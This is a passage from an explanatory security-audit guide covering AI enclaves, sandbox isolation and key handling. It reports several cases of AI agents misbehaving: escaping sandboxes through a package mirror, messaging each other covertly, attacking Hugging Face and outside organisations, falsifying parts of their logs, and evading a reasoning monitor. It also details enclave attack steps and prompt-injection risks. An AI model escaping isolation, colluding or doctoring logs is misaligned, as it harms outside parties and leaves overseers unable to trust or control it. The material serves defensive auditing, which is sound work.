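The orchestrator can rely on the GPU check without repeating it because the code that performs the check is part of the CVM's measured software. But the expected values come through the host, which is the suspected attacker, so the CVM must confirm that they came from Nvidia. Meta states that the CVM validates every file it receives from the host but does not explain how the CVM validates these values.

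### Weak defences inside the enclave

The auditors also considered what an attacker could do after getting past the enclave's outer protections. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the program handling users' messages ran as root, the Linux account with full administrative rights (finding PKA). A bug in that program could have given an attacker control of much more than the program itself. The enclave also stored its connection key unencrypted, so an attacker with root access could probably have taken the key too.

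The kernel also lacked some optional protections that make bugs harder to exploit or remove features the enclave does not need (finding 4CG). For example, Trail of Bits found that the enclave's kernel had not enabled its defences against Spectre (TOB-WAPI-25), a family of attacks that infer secrets from work a processor does in advance and then discards. NCC Group rated the root and kernel findings as low risk, and Trail of Bits rated the Spectre finding as informational. The root problem, at least, would have helped an attacker only in combination with another flaw.

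Meta fixed all three. According to its white paper, the kernel now follows the recommendations of the Linux Kernel Self-Protection Project and loads no additional modules except GPU drivers. The application runs in a container inside the CVM, so an attacker who compromises the application must still escape the container to reach the rest of the enclave.

In a related finding (2QT), NCC Group reported that the programs running the model lacked common protections that a compiler can add. Meta initially accepted the risk and left the programs unchanged. According to the 2026 white paper, Meta now compiles its model-serving software, vLLM, with "best-practice security flags", so it appears to have made at least part of the improvement after the audit.

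### Measured or hostile

Trail of Bits concludes from the environment-variable and ACPI findings that an enclave must either include any given input in its measured start-up or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta's fixes use both options. According to Trail of Bits, ACPI tables now affect the measurement. The enclave inspects the environment variables because they can vary. The rule also fits the network interfaces, the I/O ports and the GPU, since an enclave should refuse an unexpected device and verify one it needs.

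However, measuring an input does not help if the enclave ignores the result. The WhatsApp enclaves checked model files and other private data against approved digests before loading them, but the main service would start even if this check failed (TOB-WAPI-23). A configuration file told Linux to run the check first, but the tool that built the image ignored the line meant to stop the service from starting unless the check succeeded. When the auditors altered one of the files, the check reported an error but the service started normally. Meta has since fixed this.

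A correctly measured file can also be malicious. Meta stored its models in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a program loads the file (TOB-WAPI-15). Only reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements could inspect these models, and attackers know ways to hide code in them. Meta now uses a format that holds only the model's numbers and cannot carry such code.

Some inputs, including the messages themselves, cannot be measured in advance. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the model enclave did not verify who was calling it. An insider could have temporarily replaced the orchestrator with a hostile program, used it to compromise the model enclave, then restored the real orchestrator and waited for it to send messages to that enclave. The auditors considered the risk limited because the model server keeps nothing from previous requests, but the server still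 has to withstand hostile ones. Meta lists direct attacks by insiders on these enclaves among its current threats and relies on hardened programs and containers to resist them.

The rule is less useful for information that leaks out. Encryption conceals the words of a summary but not its length. A group of engineers could train a model to add thousands of invisible characters whenever a chat contained certain keywords, then watch the network for unusually long replies (TOB-WAPI-16). Hess and colleagues recommended padding the replies so that more of them have the same length. Meta left the finding unresolved, arguing that the attack would be difficult and would reveal little about users it could not identify. In another finding that Meta has not resolved, the auditors warned that a program sharing the processor might learn something about a user's text from traces in the cache while the enclave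 prepares the text for the model (TOB-WAPI-26).

Trail of Bits rated eight findings as high severity. Three of them (the environment variables, the ACPI tables and the GPU) concern what an enclave accepted from its host. Four others concern evidence that the phone accepted too readily, such as old attestation reports and false firmware versions. The rule covers these four if it also requires the phone to treat everything from Meta's servers as potentially hostile. It does not cover the eighth finding, that outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's software from source.

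### Changes since the audits

The service described in Meta's 2026 white paper does more than the one the auditors examined in early 2025, and its enclave has some new connections to the outside world. Meta has since secured one input, the clock, which a hostile host could set to a false time. The disk that Trail of Bits examined included the settings file for the program that synchronises the clock. Meta now gets a signed time from a network service when the enclave starts and then uses a counter in AMD's processor that the hypervisor cannot alter.

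The host now supplies the application's container through a shared folder. The enclave copies the container before measuring it, because the host could otherwise replace the file between the check and its use. Another channel stays open while the enclave runs, and Meta uses it to deliver updated lists of revoked software and to diagnose faults remotely. The diagnostic program is part of the measured image and offers a fixed set of commands, and Meta limits how often operators can use some of them. Even so, a permanent channel gives an attacker another place to look for bugs.

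NCC Group considered the traffic inside the GPU system secure because each model used a single GPU. It warned that a later version with several GPUs could be vulnerable, although an attacker would need physical access and special equipment. Meta's white paper now covers uses that need more than one H100, so the unencrypted link between these GPUs has become relevant.

Web search is a bigger change because it deliberately sends information out of the enclave. When a model needs current information, it writes a search query based on the conversation. The enclave sends the query in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, shows the user each query and lets them turn the feature off. The model can make up to five queries per request, each up to 100 characters long, so up to 500 characters can leave the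 enclave per request.

This weakens one of NCC Group's conclusions. Bakos Lang and colleagues did not consider prompt injection (hidden instructions in a message that mislead the model) a serious risk to the service, because the model they reviewed could do little besides write a summary. They noted that a malicious message might trick it into adding a link that leaked the conversation if the user clicked on it. A model with web search could put private details into a query without the user clicking anything. In its white paper, Meta says it limits the number of queries partly because of this risk, but it also dismisses prompt injection on the grounds that features "do not share any data with anyone else", which cannot be true of features that search the web.

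### Is the software or the hardware at fault?

Trail of Bits concludes that the problems it found were gaps in implementation and deployment, and that the enclave model itself is sound. The fixes support this view, since Meta repaired the most serious host-interface flaws by changing its own software and did not need AMD or Nvidia to redesign a chip.

Bakos Lang and colleagues are more cautious about the hardware, because Meta's guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and Nvidia's technologies, which are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". For example, researchers had recently found a way to forge signatures on updates to AMD's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. NCC Group judged that the phone could still detect a vulnerable processor by requiring a sufficiently recent patch level. However, such checks cannot protect users from undiscovered flaws.

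These views are compatible, since the enclave model can be sound even if particular chips have flaws. But Trail of Bits' findings are weak evidence about the chips. Its audit mostly excluded them, so it was always likely to find most problems in Meta's software.

The ACPI finding also shows that implementation and hardware are hard to separate. Meta's enclave ran the tables, but AMD's launch measurement did not cover them, so each company using the technology had to close the gap itself. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes. A customer choosing an enclave service therefore needs evidence of how the provider has handled these inputs, even if another company using the same chips has passed an audit.

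## How do sandboxes and shared clusters fail?

A sandbox, unlike an enclave, has to restrict the code running inside it, which may have been written by an AI model or uploaded by a customer. An auditor therefore assumes this code is hostile and works out whether it could reach the internet, stored credentials, the host machine, or the data of other users of the same cluster (a group of machines that run as one system).

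An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved most of these. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in a security test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software, so OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards its public models have. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks were the most likely to look for other ways to pass.

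### Routes out of the sandbox

Egress is any route by which data or connections can leave an isolated environment. Blocking a sandbox's direct internet connections may leave indirect routes open, because sandboxed code usually needs a few internal services, which may have connections of their own. An auditor can map these connections by drawing an arrow from A to B wherever A can send requests to B. If any chain of arrows leads from the sandbox to the internet, the sandbox is isolated only if a service along that chain blocks its requests.

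Name lookup, one such service, turns a web address into the number that computers use to connect. If the local server doesn't have that number, it forwards the request to outside servers. A sandbox with no other connection can therefore still leak small amounts of data in the names it looks up, so an auditor checks whether code inside the sandbox can look up any name.

A package mirror keeps internal copies of public software so that sandboxed code can install programs without contacting the public site. The mirror has to contact that site instead, so it needs internet access.

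OpenAI's mirror, a product called Artifactory, became the agents' main way out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. Network controls blocked the direct connection but did not close the route through the mirror, and the agent exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send the requests instead.

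Agents first reached the internet through the mirror on 26 May, during a training run, and a month later agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over it. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the mirror offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Agents found another way through the next day. The fixes had left the route in place, and a complex program with internet access is likely to have undiscovered flaws. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes.

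Auditors also need to check the routes that a company allows on purpose. Some of OpenAI's research sandboxes could read web pages through a controlled cache. In May, agents in an unrelated experiment also used the cache to send data out, and set up their own relay on Hugging Face with access tokens that users had accidentally published. Auditors should check whether code can send data to each permitted destination as well as fetch from it.

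### Shared credentials and caches

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes used the same credential to install packages from the mirror. The credential also let agents leave files on the mirror for other agents to read, so they could misuse it without exploiting any flaw. The agents later found a flaw that let them exchange it for an administrator's credential. An auditor looks for every credential that code in the sandbox can reach, then works out everything each one permits, which is often more than its intended use. For isolation, the safest credential is one that never enters the sandbox. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the keys for calling its models outside the test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

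Sandboxes also have to be isolated from each other, which a company can easily overlook if it focuses mainly on isolating them from the internet. OpenAI did not intend its ExploitGym agents to communicate, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the mirror. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

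OpenAI's repairs in early July removed the shared credential and erased the earlier messages. The agents then wrote new messages as folder names in the mirror's cache, which required only permission to install packages. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Artifactory does not seem to have been designed to hide one user's activity from another. If so, OpenAI was relying on the mirror for a kind of isolation that its makers had never promised. An auditor can test for this by acting in one sandbox and looking for any trace in another.

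### The layer beneath the container

If a sandbox is a container, an auditor also examines the container runtime, the program that starts the container and applies its limits. GPUs make this harder because a helper program with administrator rights on the host has to connect the GPU and its driver files to the container. The helper takes some instructions from the container's image, which a customer may have written if the host is part of a cloud service. A mistake in the helper can therefore give the customer's code control of the host.

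Nvidia's helper, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, has failed in this way more than once. In September 2024 Nvidia patched a flaw, found by the cloud security company Wiz, that let a malicious image reach the host's files. The patch was incomplete, so Nvidia issued another in early 2025. In July 2025 it patched a different escape, also found by Wiz. The vulnerable versions are now old, but an auditor still has to check which version each host runs, because correct settings do not help if the program that applies them has a known flaw.

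Incomplete fixes also occur outside GPU software. OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer, had one in January 2026. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found the container sandbox could still be bypassed after a security update, and that the developers corrected this in the next version. It is worth having auditors test a fix against variations of the original attack as well as the attack itself.

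Two of OpenAI's agents also broke out of their containers, independently gaining full administrative rights on the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, and applies network restrictions both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Code that escapes from a sandbox should still face the cluster's restrictions unless it can change them, which OpenAI says it has added controls to prevent.

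Anthropic has moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation and is using unreleased models to look for weaknesses in its virtual machines. It searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though nothing outside was compromised as a result.

### Separation between customers

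An attacker who escapes from a container on a shared cluster may reach other customers' data. Wiz demonstrated this risk in 2024 on three AI cloud services, each time starting as an ordinary customer. At Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers uploaded a model that ran their code and used it to gain wider access to the cluster. At Replicate, a service for running models, they reached a shared queue through which they could have read or altered other customers' requests. At SAP AI Core, which companies use to train and run models, they reached other customers' files and gained administrator rights over the cluster.

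The companies fixed these flaws, so the research doesn't show how secure the services are today. The underlying design problem has lasted longer. Each service ran code from customers who did not trust each other and relied on a container or an internal network to keep them apart. Once inside, the researchers found shared services that accepted requests without carefully checking who had sent them.

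The 2026 attack on Hugging Face followed a similar course. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the systems that process uploaded data. By OpenAI's count, agents then ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve datasets. They gained full control of at least one machine, administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged container in another, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attackers were AI agents acting without permission, and they continued for days, whereas the human researchers in 2024 stopped once they had shown what was possible.

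Another service in the incident, the AI cloud company Modal, fared better. One agent broke into a Modal customer's application, which accepted requests from anyone without authentication, and gained full control of the customer's container. It then used the container to launch further attacks, but OpenAI quotes Modal as confirming that the agent had not compromised the platform or its isolation. Modal's statement is limited evidence because the company had an interest in the answer. Still, customer separation should work this way, with one customer's mistake exposing only that customer's container. The separation did not protect outsiders, because the container could still connect to the internet.

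### Files that run code

A customer can run code on a shared service without uploading a program, by uploading a model in Python's pickle format. Pickle files can carry code that runs when the service loads them. An auditor looks for every place where a system loads such files and checks what the loading program could access if one of them were malicious.

Hugging Face developed a replacement called safetensors, which stores only a model's numbers and a short description of them. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) records a two-week review of it for the research group EleutherAI. Hugging Face announced afterwards that the auditors found no flaw that would let a file run code, and it made the format its default. The audit covered an early version of one library, so it is now mainly of historical value. A safe format also helps only where companies use it, and WhatsApp's enclaves were still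 loading pickle files two years later (TOB-WAPI-15).

A safe format for models also doesn't protect the rest of the system. The dangerous files in the 2026 attack were datasets. One technique exposed secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and another ran commands on those servers. An auditor should therefore treat any program that interprets uploaded files as part of the isolation boundary, and check that it runs in a sandbox with as few credentials as possible.

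### An isolation claim that nobody had tested

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in three incidents among 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. All three took place in test environments provided by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open and neither company knew.

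In one incident, a model copied credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

OpenAI and Meta also had models in Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were told they had no internet access and then attacked a real website because it happened to have the same name as the fictional target. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Meta also said its models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests, and it blamed the configuration.

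These incidents differ from OpenAI's own escape and from a third case, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where the testers had deliberately turned on internet access.

| Test | Intended internet access | How models got online | How the activity came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | None, apart from packages through a mirror | Previously unknown flaws in the mirror | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; an OpenAI security alert followed on 19 July |
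| Irregular's tests for several developers | None, according to the models' instructions | An open connection | Anthropic searched old records on 23 and 24 July |
| UK AISI's July test | Open, so that models could download tools | The testers had connected them | Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July |

A simple negative test should have exposed the open connection at Irregular. The tester tries to reach an outside address from inside the environment and starts the evaluation only if the attempt fails. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating the internet routes beforehand could have helped prevent the incidents. The fault also lasted for months. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an environment from the same partner. It had missed this incident at first because its first search left out a set of test runs that also had internet access.

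Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. This figure counts the runs in which something went wrong on a real system. The isolation boundary had failed in every run with an unintended connection, even if the model never used it, so the figure is a poor measure of how often isolation failed.

The simple test would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because its sandboxes did block direct connections. OpenAI states that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the incident but does not say how. But agents had been reaching the internet through the mirror since late May, and an internal team had seen it happen. By July the company had evidence that its claim of isolation was false, though the people deciding whether to continue the tests did not realize how significant that evidence was.

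### Who was supposed to check?

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic wrote instructions that promised no internet access, but Irregular ran an environment that provided it. Irregular's account is unclear about whether the access was a mistake. It describes the access as unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Irregular's remedies include a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with customers, which suggests that the earlier process let the two sides assume different things.

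The companies also describe the scale of the problem differently. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios, only one of which featured the fictional company whose name matched a real website. The Record reports that security experts criticized Irregular's account for leaving key questions unanswered, and notes that the account did not give the total number of incidents.

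Time pressure may have made such misunderstandings more likely. Irregular says its customers typically expect results in 48 to 72 hours. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, Chris Canal, who runs another evaluation company, says independent evaluators once had about five weeks to test a model before release and now sometimes have five days. An evaluator with three days to run thousands of simulations has little time to check the network first, unless the contract requires it.

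Responsibility can also be unclear within one company. On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the mirror to communicate and to reach other systems, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not recognise the importance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI is now writing rules on who must respond to such an alert, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

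An auditor can look for this gap by asking each party separately who configures the network, who verifies it before each run, who watches the logs and who may stop the test. If their answers differ, the boundary has no clear owner. The written scope also matters. UK AISI's instructions listed the simulated networks that models could attack and some systems they could not, but didn't explain what the models could do with the open internet. According to OpenAI, UK AISI sees this omission as a possible contributing cause.

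Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, since models often look for other routes when it does not.
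- State the permitted targets and actions as instructions, because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the test if it goes outside the agreed scope.

Monitoring cannot replace isolation. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the records of the incidents. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package because the model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. But they were tested on a known incident, and a new one may look different.

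### What outsiders examined afterwards

OpenAI gave outside researchers substantial access after the attack, but they studied the agents' behaviour more than the sandbox. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed the messages on the mirror and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

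The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. There was so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

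METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or different attempts, but until someone reconciles them, an auditor should prefer logs recorded outside the sandbox, where the code under test cannot alter them.

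OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings and suggest improvements. This comes closer to an audit, but OpenAI doesn't say what CrowdStrike examined or concluded, so readers have only OpenAI's account.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR covering its own incidents, which initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR may examine records from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with its researchers. This access is broader than the access METR describes at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes, and that a full investigation could take months.

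Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a published audit of its test environments in its accounts of these incidents. OpenAI describes an internal security assessment of its research systems and says it plans to have its own models attack them regularly. Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit titled "OpenAI OpenClaw", but an audit of that program would not show whether OpenAI's test sandboxes are sealed.

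## How does key handling fail?

OpenAI's agents could misuse the package mirror partly because their sandboxes held a working credential for it. Auditors look for such weaknesses by tracing each key or credential from creation to retirement, because a company can store a key securely and still give it to the wrong program or keep accepting it after a thief has copied it.

| Stage | What an auditor asks |
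|---|---|
| Creation | Who generates the key, where, and from what source of randomness? |
| Storage | Where does the key exist unencrypted, and who can read that place? |
| Distribution | How does each user know that a public key is the right one, and the same one that everyone else has? |
| Use | Who can decrypt or sign with the key, and what must they prove first? |
| Rotation | How often does the company replace the key, and does anyone still accept the old one? |
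| Revocation | How quickly can the company make everyone reject a stolen key? |
| Destruction | When does the last copy disappear, and what could someone who recorded traffic still decrypt? |

### A sound design: Hyperdisk

Google Cloud's Confidential Hyperdisk addresses most of these questions well. Google claims that the data encryption key (DEK) for a customer's disk exists unencrypted only in a hardware security module (HSM) and in an enclave on the machine that reads and writes the disk. Visinescu reviewed the design documents and found no weakness that would expose the DEK anywhere else.

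| Place | What it holds | What a thief could read from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | The customer's key, and the DEK while creating or mounting a disk | Everything, but the hardware resists extraction |
| Disk metadata | The DEK, wrapped under the customer's key | Nothing without the HSM |
| Connection from HSM to enclave | The DEK, wrapped under the enclave's temporary public key | Nothing without the enclave's private key |
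| Enclave | The DEK, while the disk is in use | The customer's data, if the memory encryption fails |
| Disk | The customer's data, encrypted with the DEK | Nothing without the DEK |

The hardware security module (HSM) generates the customer's key and the data encryption key (DEK) with its own random-number generator, so no administrator chooses or sees either. Google's software also logs each time someone creates, mounts or unmounts a disk, so an auditor can compare the log with the customer's own records. Google shreds or re-encrypts drives when it retires them.

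The hand-over of the DEK to the enclave deserves the closest attention because the key management service (KMS) wraps the DEK for whoever owns the public key it receives. An administrator who managed to substitute their own public key could decrypt the DEK, so the KMS needs evidence that the public key came from a genuine enclave. Visinescu mentions controls that Google uses between these components, including checks on where software came from, but they were outside the audit's scope. The published report, from which Google removed some details, does not explain how the KMS identifies the enclave.

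The design also protects the key better than it protects the data. A program outside the enclave sends in data to be encrypted and receives data that the enclave has decrypted. Someone who took over that program during a session could have the enclave decrypt the disk without seeing the DEK. Visinescu tells users to "rest assured that only they have access to their data", which goes further than the two properties NCC Group set out to check.

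### Creation

Anyone who can predict the random numbers used to make a key can work out the key. An enclave usually gets these numbers from its kernel, which keeps the generator's state in memory. Hess and colleagues describe a possible attack on WhatsApp's enclaves in which engineers install a special memory device in the host. They then use it to replay an old copy of the memory page that holds the generator's seed, which makes the kernel repeat earlier values. Some encryption methods become insecure if a program uses the same value twice, and the auditors expected the attack to compromise the enclave.

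AMD lets a virtual machine refuse to run on a host with such a device, but WhatsApp's app did not enforce this and other guest-policy protections (TOB-WAPI-9). An auditor therefore needs to check whether the host can interfere with the random-number generator's memory, as well as which generator is used.

### Storage

Confidential virtual machines (CVMs) often store data on a disk that the host controls. Many encrypt it with LUKS2, the standard Linux format for encrypted disks. In October 2025 Trail of Bits disclosed that eight confidential-computing systems used LUKS2 in a way that let a malicious host bypass the encryption. A LUKS2 disk starts with a header that names the cipher, and the host can rewrite this header:

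1. The host changes the header to name the "null" cipher, which leaves data exactly as it is.
2. The CVM reads the header and opens the disk without an error, because the null cipher ignores the key.
3. The CVM writes its secrets to the disk, and the host reads them.

The host can carry out this attack without learning the disk key. LUKS2's designers mainly wanted to protect a lost or stolen disk, but a CVM has to keep using a disk that an attacker can alter. To prevent the attack, the CVM can copy the header into its protected memory, check that the copy names the expected cipher, and use that copy to open the disk. If it checked the header on the disk instead, the host could change the header after the check.

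Tools for AI agents often store credentials without protection. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside services such as a code repository or a database. Trail of Bits reported in April 2025 that many MCP programs kept long-lived access keys in plain text files, often with permissions that let every account on the computer read them. Malware or an agent following hostile instructions could copy these keys. Developers can instead store keys in the operating system's credential store and use short-lived keys that permit only the necessary actions.

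Credentials can also end up in logs. Hess and colleagues found that nothing prevented WhatsApp's app from logging its anonymous tokens, and that Meta engineers with the right permissions could read its logs in plain text (TOB-WAPI-5). The app did log one form of the token, the disguised form that Meta's server sees anyway. Logging the final form beside a user's identity could link that person to their requests. Meta left this low-severity finding unresolved and said it relies on code review and collecting little data.

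### Distribution

A company can identify users by giving each one a different public key. Both audits found that Meta could have used this method to get around Fastly's relay and work out who had sent a request.

The simplest case involved the key for Meta's gateway (TOB-WAPI-3, and PRD in NCC Group's report). The app encrypts each request with this key before sending it to the relay. It fetched the key from Meta about once a day, over a connection that identified the user. Suppose an insider wanted to read the messages of a user named Alice:

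1. The insider creates a second key pair and has Meta's server send its public key to Alice's app. Everyone else gets the usual key.
2. Alice requests a summary, and the relay removes her internet address.
3. The gateway finds that only the second private key can decrypt the request, so it must be hers.
4. The gateway sends the request to an enclave that the insider has already compromised.

Meta could also have marked Alice's requests without a second key, by offering her an unusual encryption algorithm. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the same configuration file lists the algorithms the app may use, and each request names the one the app chose.

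The anonymous tokens had a similar weakness (TOB-WAPI-1). Meta's token server has a secret number s and a public key Y = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a known number, but nobody can feasibly recover s from Y. To get a token, the app picks a random string x, converts it to a point H(x), picks a random number r and sends

B = H(x) + rG

The server returns S = sB. The app then removes the disguise by subtracting rY:

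T = S − rY = sH(x) + srG − rsG = sH(x)

Later the app sends x with a digest of x and T, and the server computes sH(x) to check the digest. Because r hid x in the first exchange, the server cannot tell which account requested the token. But the app also fetched Y from the server with each token request, about every two days. If the server used a different secret for Alice, only that secret would validate her token, which would identify her.

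A malicious server could also have sent Alice a random point instead of sB (TOB-WAPI-2). Her token would then fail, and Meta could redirect the request that contained it. The server must now supply a mathematical proof that it used the secret number behind Y, and the app rejects a token without one.

To fix the other two problems, Meta signs the key files and Fastly distributes them. The app checks Meta's signature with a public key in its own code, and Bakos Lang and colleagues add that the files expire quickly. Users are protected because Fastly gives everyone the same file. With the signature alone, Meta could still sign a special file for one user. Users do not have to trust anyone new, because Fastly could already identify them by working with Meta. However, Fastly's contract is with Meta, and NCC Group notes that users ultimately rely on the threat of damage to Fastly's reputation if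 anyone discovered such an arrangement.

### Use: Google's chain of approvals

Google's Private AI Compute restricts who can decrypt users' requests. Anderson and colleagues describe the chain from the phone to Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network:

1. The phone's software contains the public key of the frontend, the server that receives requests. The phone uses this key to set up an encrypted session.
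2. The private key stays in Keystore, so the frontend has to ask Keystore to decrypt on its behalf.
3. The frontend sends its attestation report to Borg Prime.
4. Borg Prime checks that the frontend is running the approved software in a genuine enclave, then signs an authorisation token that is valid for a limited time.
5. The frontend shows the token to Keystore, which performs the decryption.

The servers behind the frontend don't use Keystore. Each one generates a key pair when it starts and gets a token for the public key from Borg Prime, which lets the servers authenticate each other. A false clock could make an expired token look valid, so Google uses a time service with cryptographic protection against forged messages.

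The phone relies on Keystore to refuse servers that don't have a token, and on Borg Prime to issue tokens only to genuine servers. An administrator who copies the frontend's files doesn't get its private key, and one who alters the frontend's software shouldn't get a token.

If Borg Prime issued a fraudulent token, these protections would fail. Google could run a frontend that sent a copy of every request elsewhere, and Keystore would decrypt for it as usual. Only the relay that hides users' internet addresses would still protect them, by making it harder to pick out one person's requests. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google as an organisation could arrange this, but that a single insider could not, because Google manages Borg Prime, Keystore and its AI chips under separate procedures. They consider Google's power to do this unavoidable, since it designs the chips that process the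 unencrypted requests.

That argument is sound but incomplete, because some ways of using the power are much easier than others. Google would have to build a leak into a chip before manufacturing it, whereas it could issue a fraudulent token at any time and stop the next day. Meta has less freedom of this kind with WhatsApp, because the app checks AMD's signature itself. NCC Group's list of in-scope components also does not name Borg Prime or Keystore, so the conclusion that no single insider could subvert them seems to depend heavily on Google's description of its own procedures.

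NCC Group also found a weakness in how the phone and frontend set up their connection. They use Oak Session, an open-source library from Google, which did not keep a full transcript of the set-up messages (finding DR3). In a protocol with a full transcript, each side computes a digest of all the messages so far:

h = H(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ)

In Oak Session, the two sides exchange attestation messages before they agree on encryption keys, so an attacker on the network can read these messages and try to alter them. Each side computes a digest h of the messages. If an attacker changes a message that the digest covers, the two sides get different values of h and end the connection, but if the digest leaves out message m₁, the attacker can change m₁ without affecting h.

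Anderson and colleagues warn that the gap might allow various attacks, but do not demonstrate one. They rated the risk low and could not determine how easy the gap would be to exploit. In November 2025, Google was still designing a fix that would record and verify the complete exchange.

### Use: old attestation reports

At the time of Trail of Bits' audit, WhatsApp's app did not yet send the random number that detects replays, so a server could present the same attestation report to any number of phones (TOB-WAPI-7). Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers with no physical access to the production servers could have used this:

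1. They buy an ordinary AMD server processor and start the genuine WhatsApp software on it, so the measurement is correct.
2. The enclave generates a connection key pair. The chip signs a report that contains a digest of the public key.
3. The engineers attack the machine's memory with special hardware until they obtain the private key.
4. They copy the key and the report to an ordinary computer and place it in Meta's network, between the gateway and the real enclaves.
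5. A phone connects. The computer presents the saved report and proves that it holds the matching private key, so the phone sends the user's messages.
6. The computer records the messages and forwards them to a real enclave, so the user gets a normal summary.

The engineers need to steal a key only once, on a machine they own. They can crash the machine repeatedly without anyone noticing. Some timing attacks need millions of signatures to infer a key, and these would also be easier to collect in private than from a server in use. Once stolen, the key would work without further access to any AMD chip.

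Meta fixed this by adding the random number. If pk is the public connection key, the old report contained H(pk). The auditors recommended including the phone's random number, n, in the digest:

H(pk, n)

A saved report contains the wrong random number n, so the phone rejects it. The thief would need a new report, which only the chip's attestation key can sign. An attacker who kept control of a compromised enclave could still request new reports from it, but would have to keep that control for as long as they wanted to read messages. Meta later told NCC Group that it had also tied the enclave's connection certificates to these random numbers, which shortens the time a stolen key is useful.

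### Rotation

An AMD chip derives its attestation key from a permanent secret and its firmware versions, so the key changes when the firmware does. Firmware can derive the keys for older versions but not for newer ones. If AMD fixes a flaw, an updated chip can therefore prove it has the fix by signing with the new key.

A phone can learn the firmware version from two places. The firmware writes one version number into the attestation report, and AMD puts another into the certificate for the key. WhatsApp's app checked only the number in the report (TOB-WAPI-8), which malicious firmware could falsify:

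1. An engineer obtains an AMD chip with outdated firmware.
2. The engineer uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to load malicious firmware.
3. This firmware creates a report with WhatsApp's correct measurement, the engineer's own connection key and AMD's latest recommended version numbers.
4. It signs the report with the key for the old version.
5. The app finds a valid signature and an acceptable version number, and connects.

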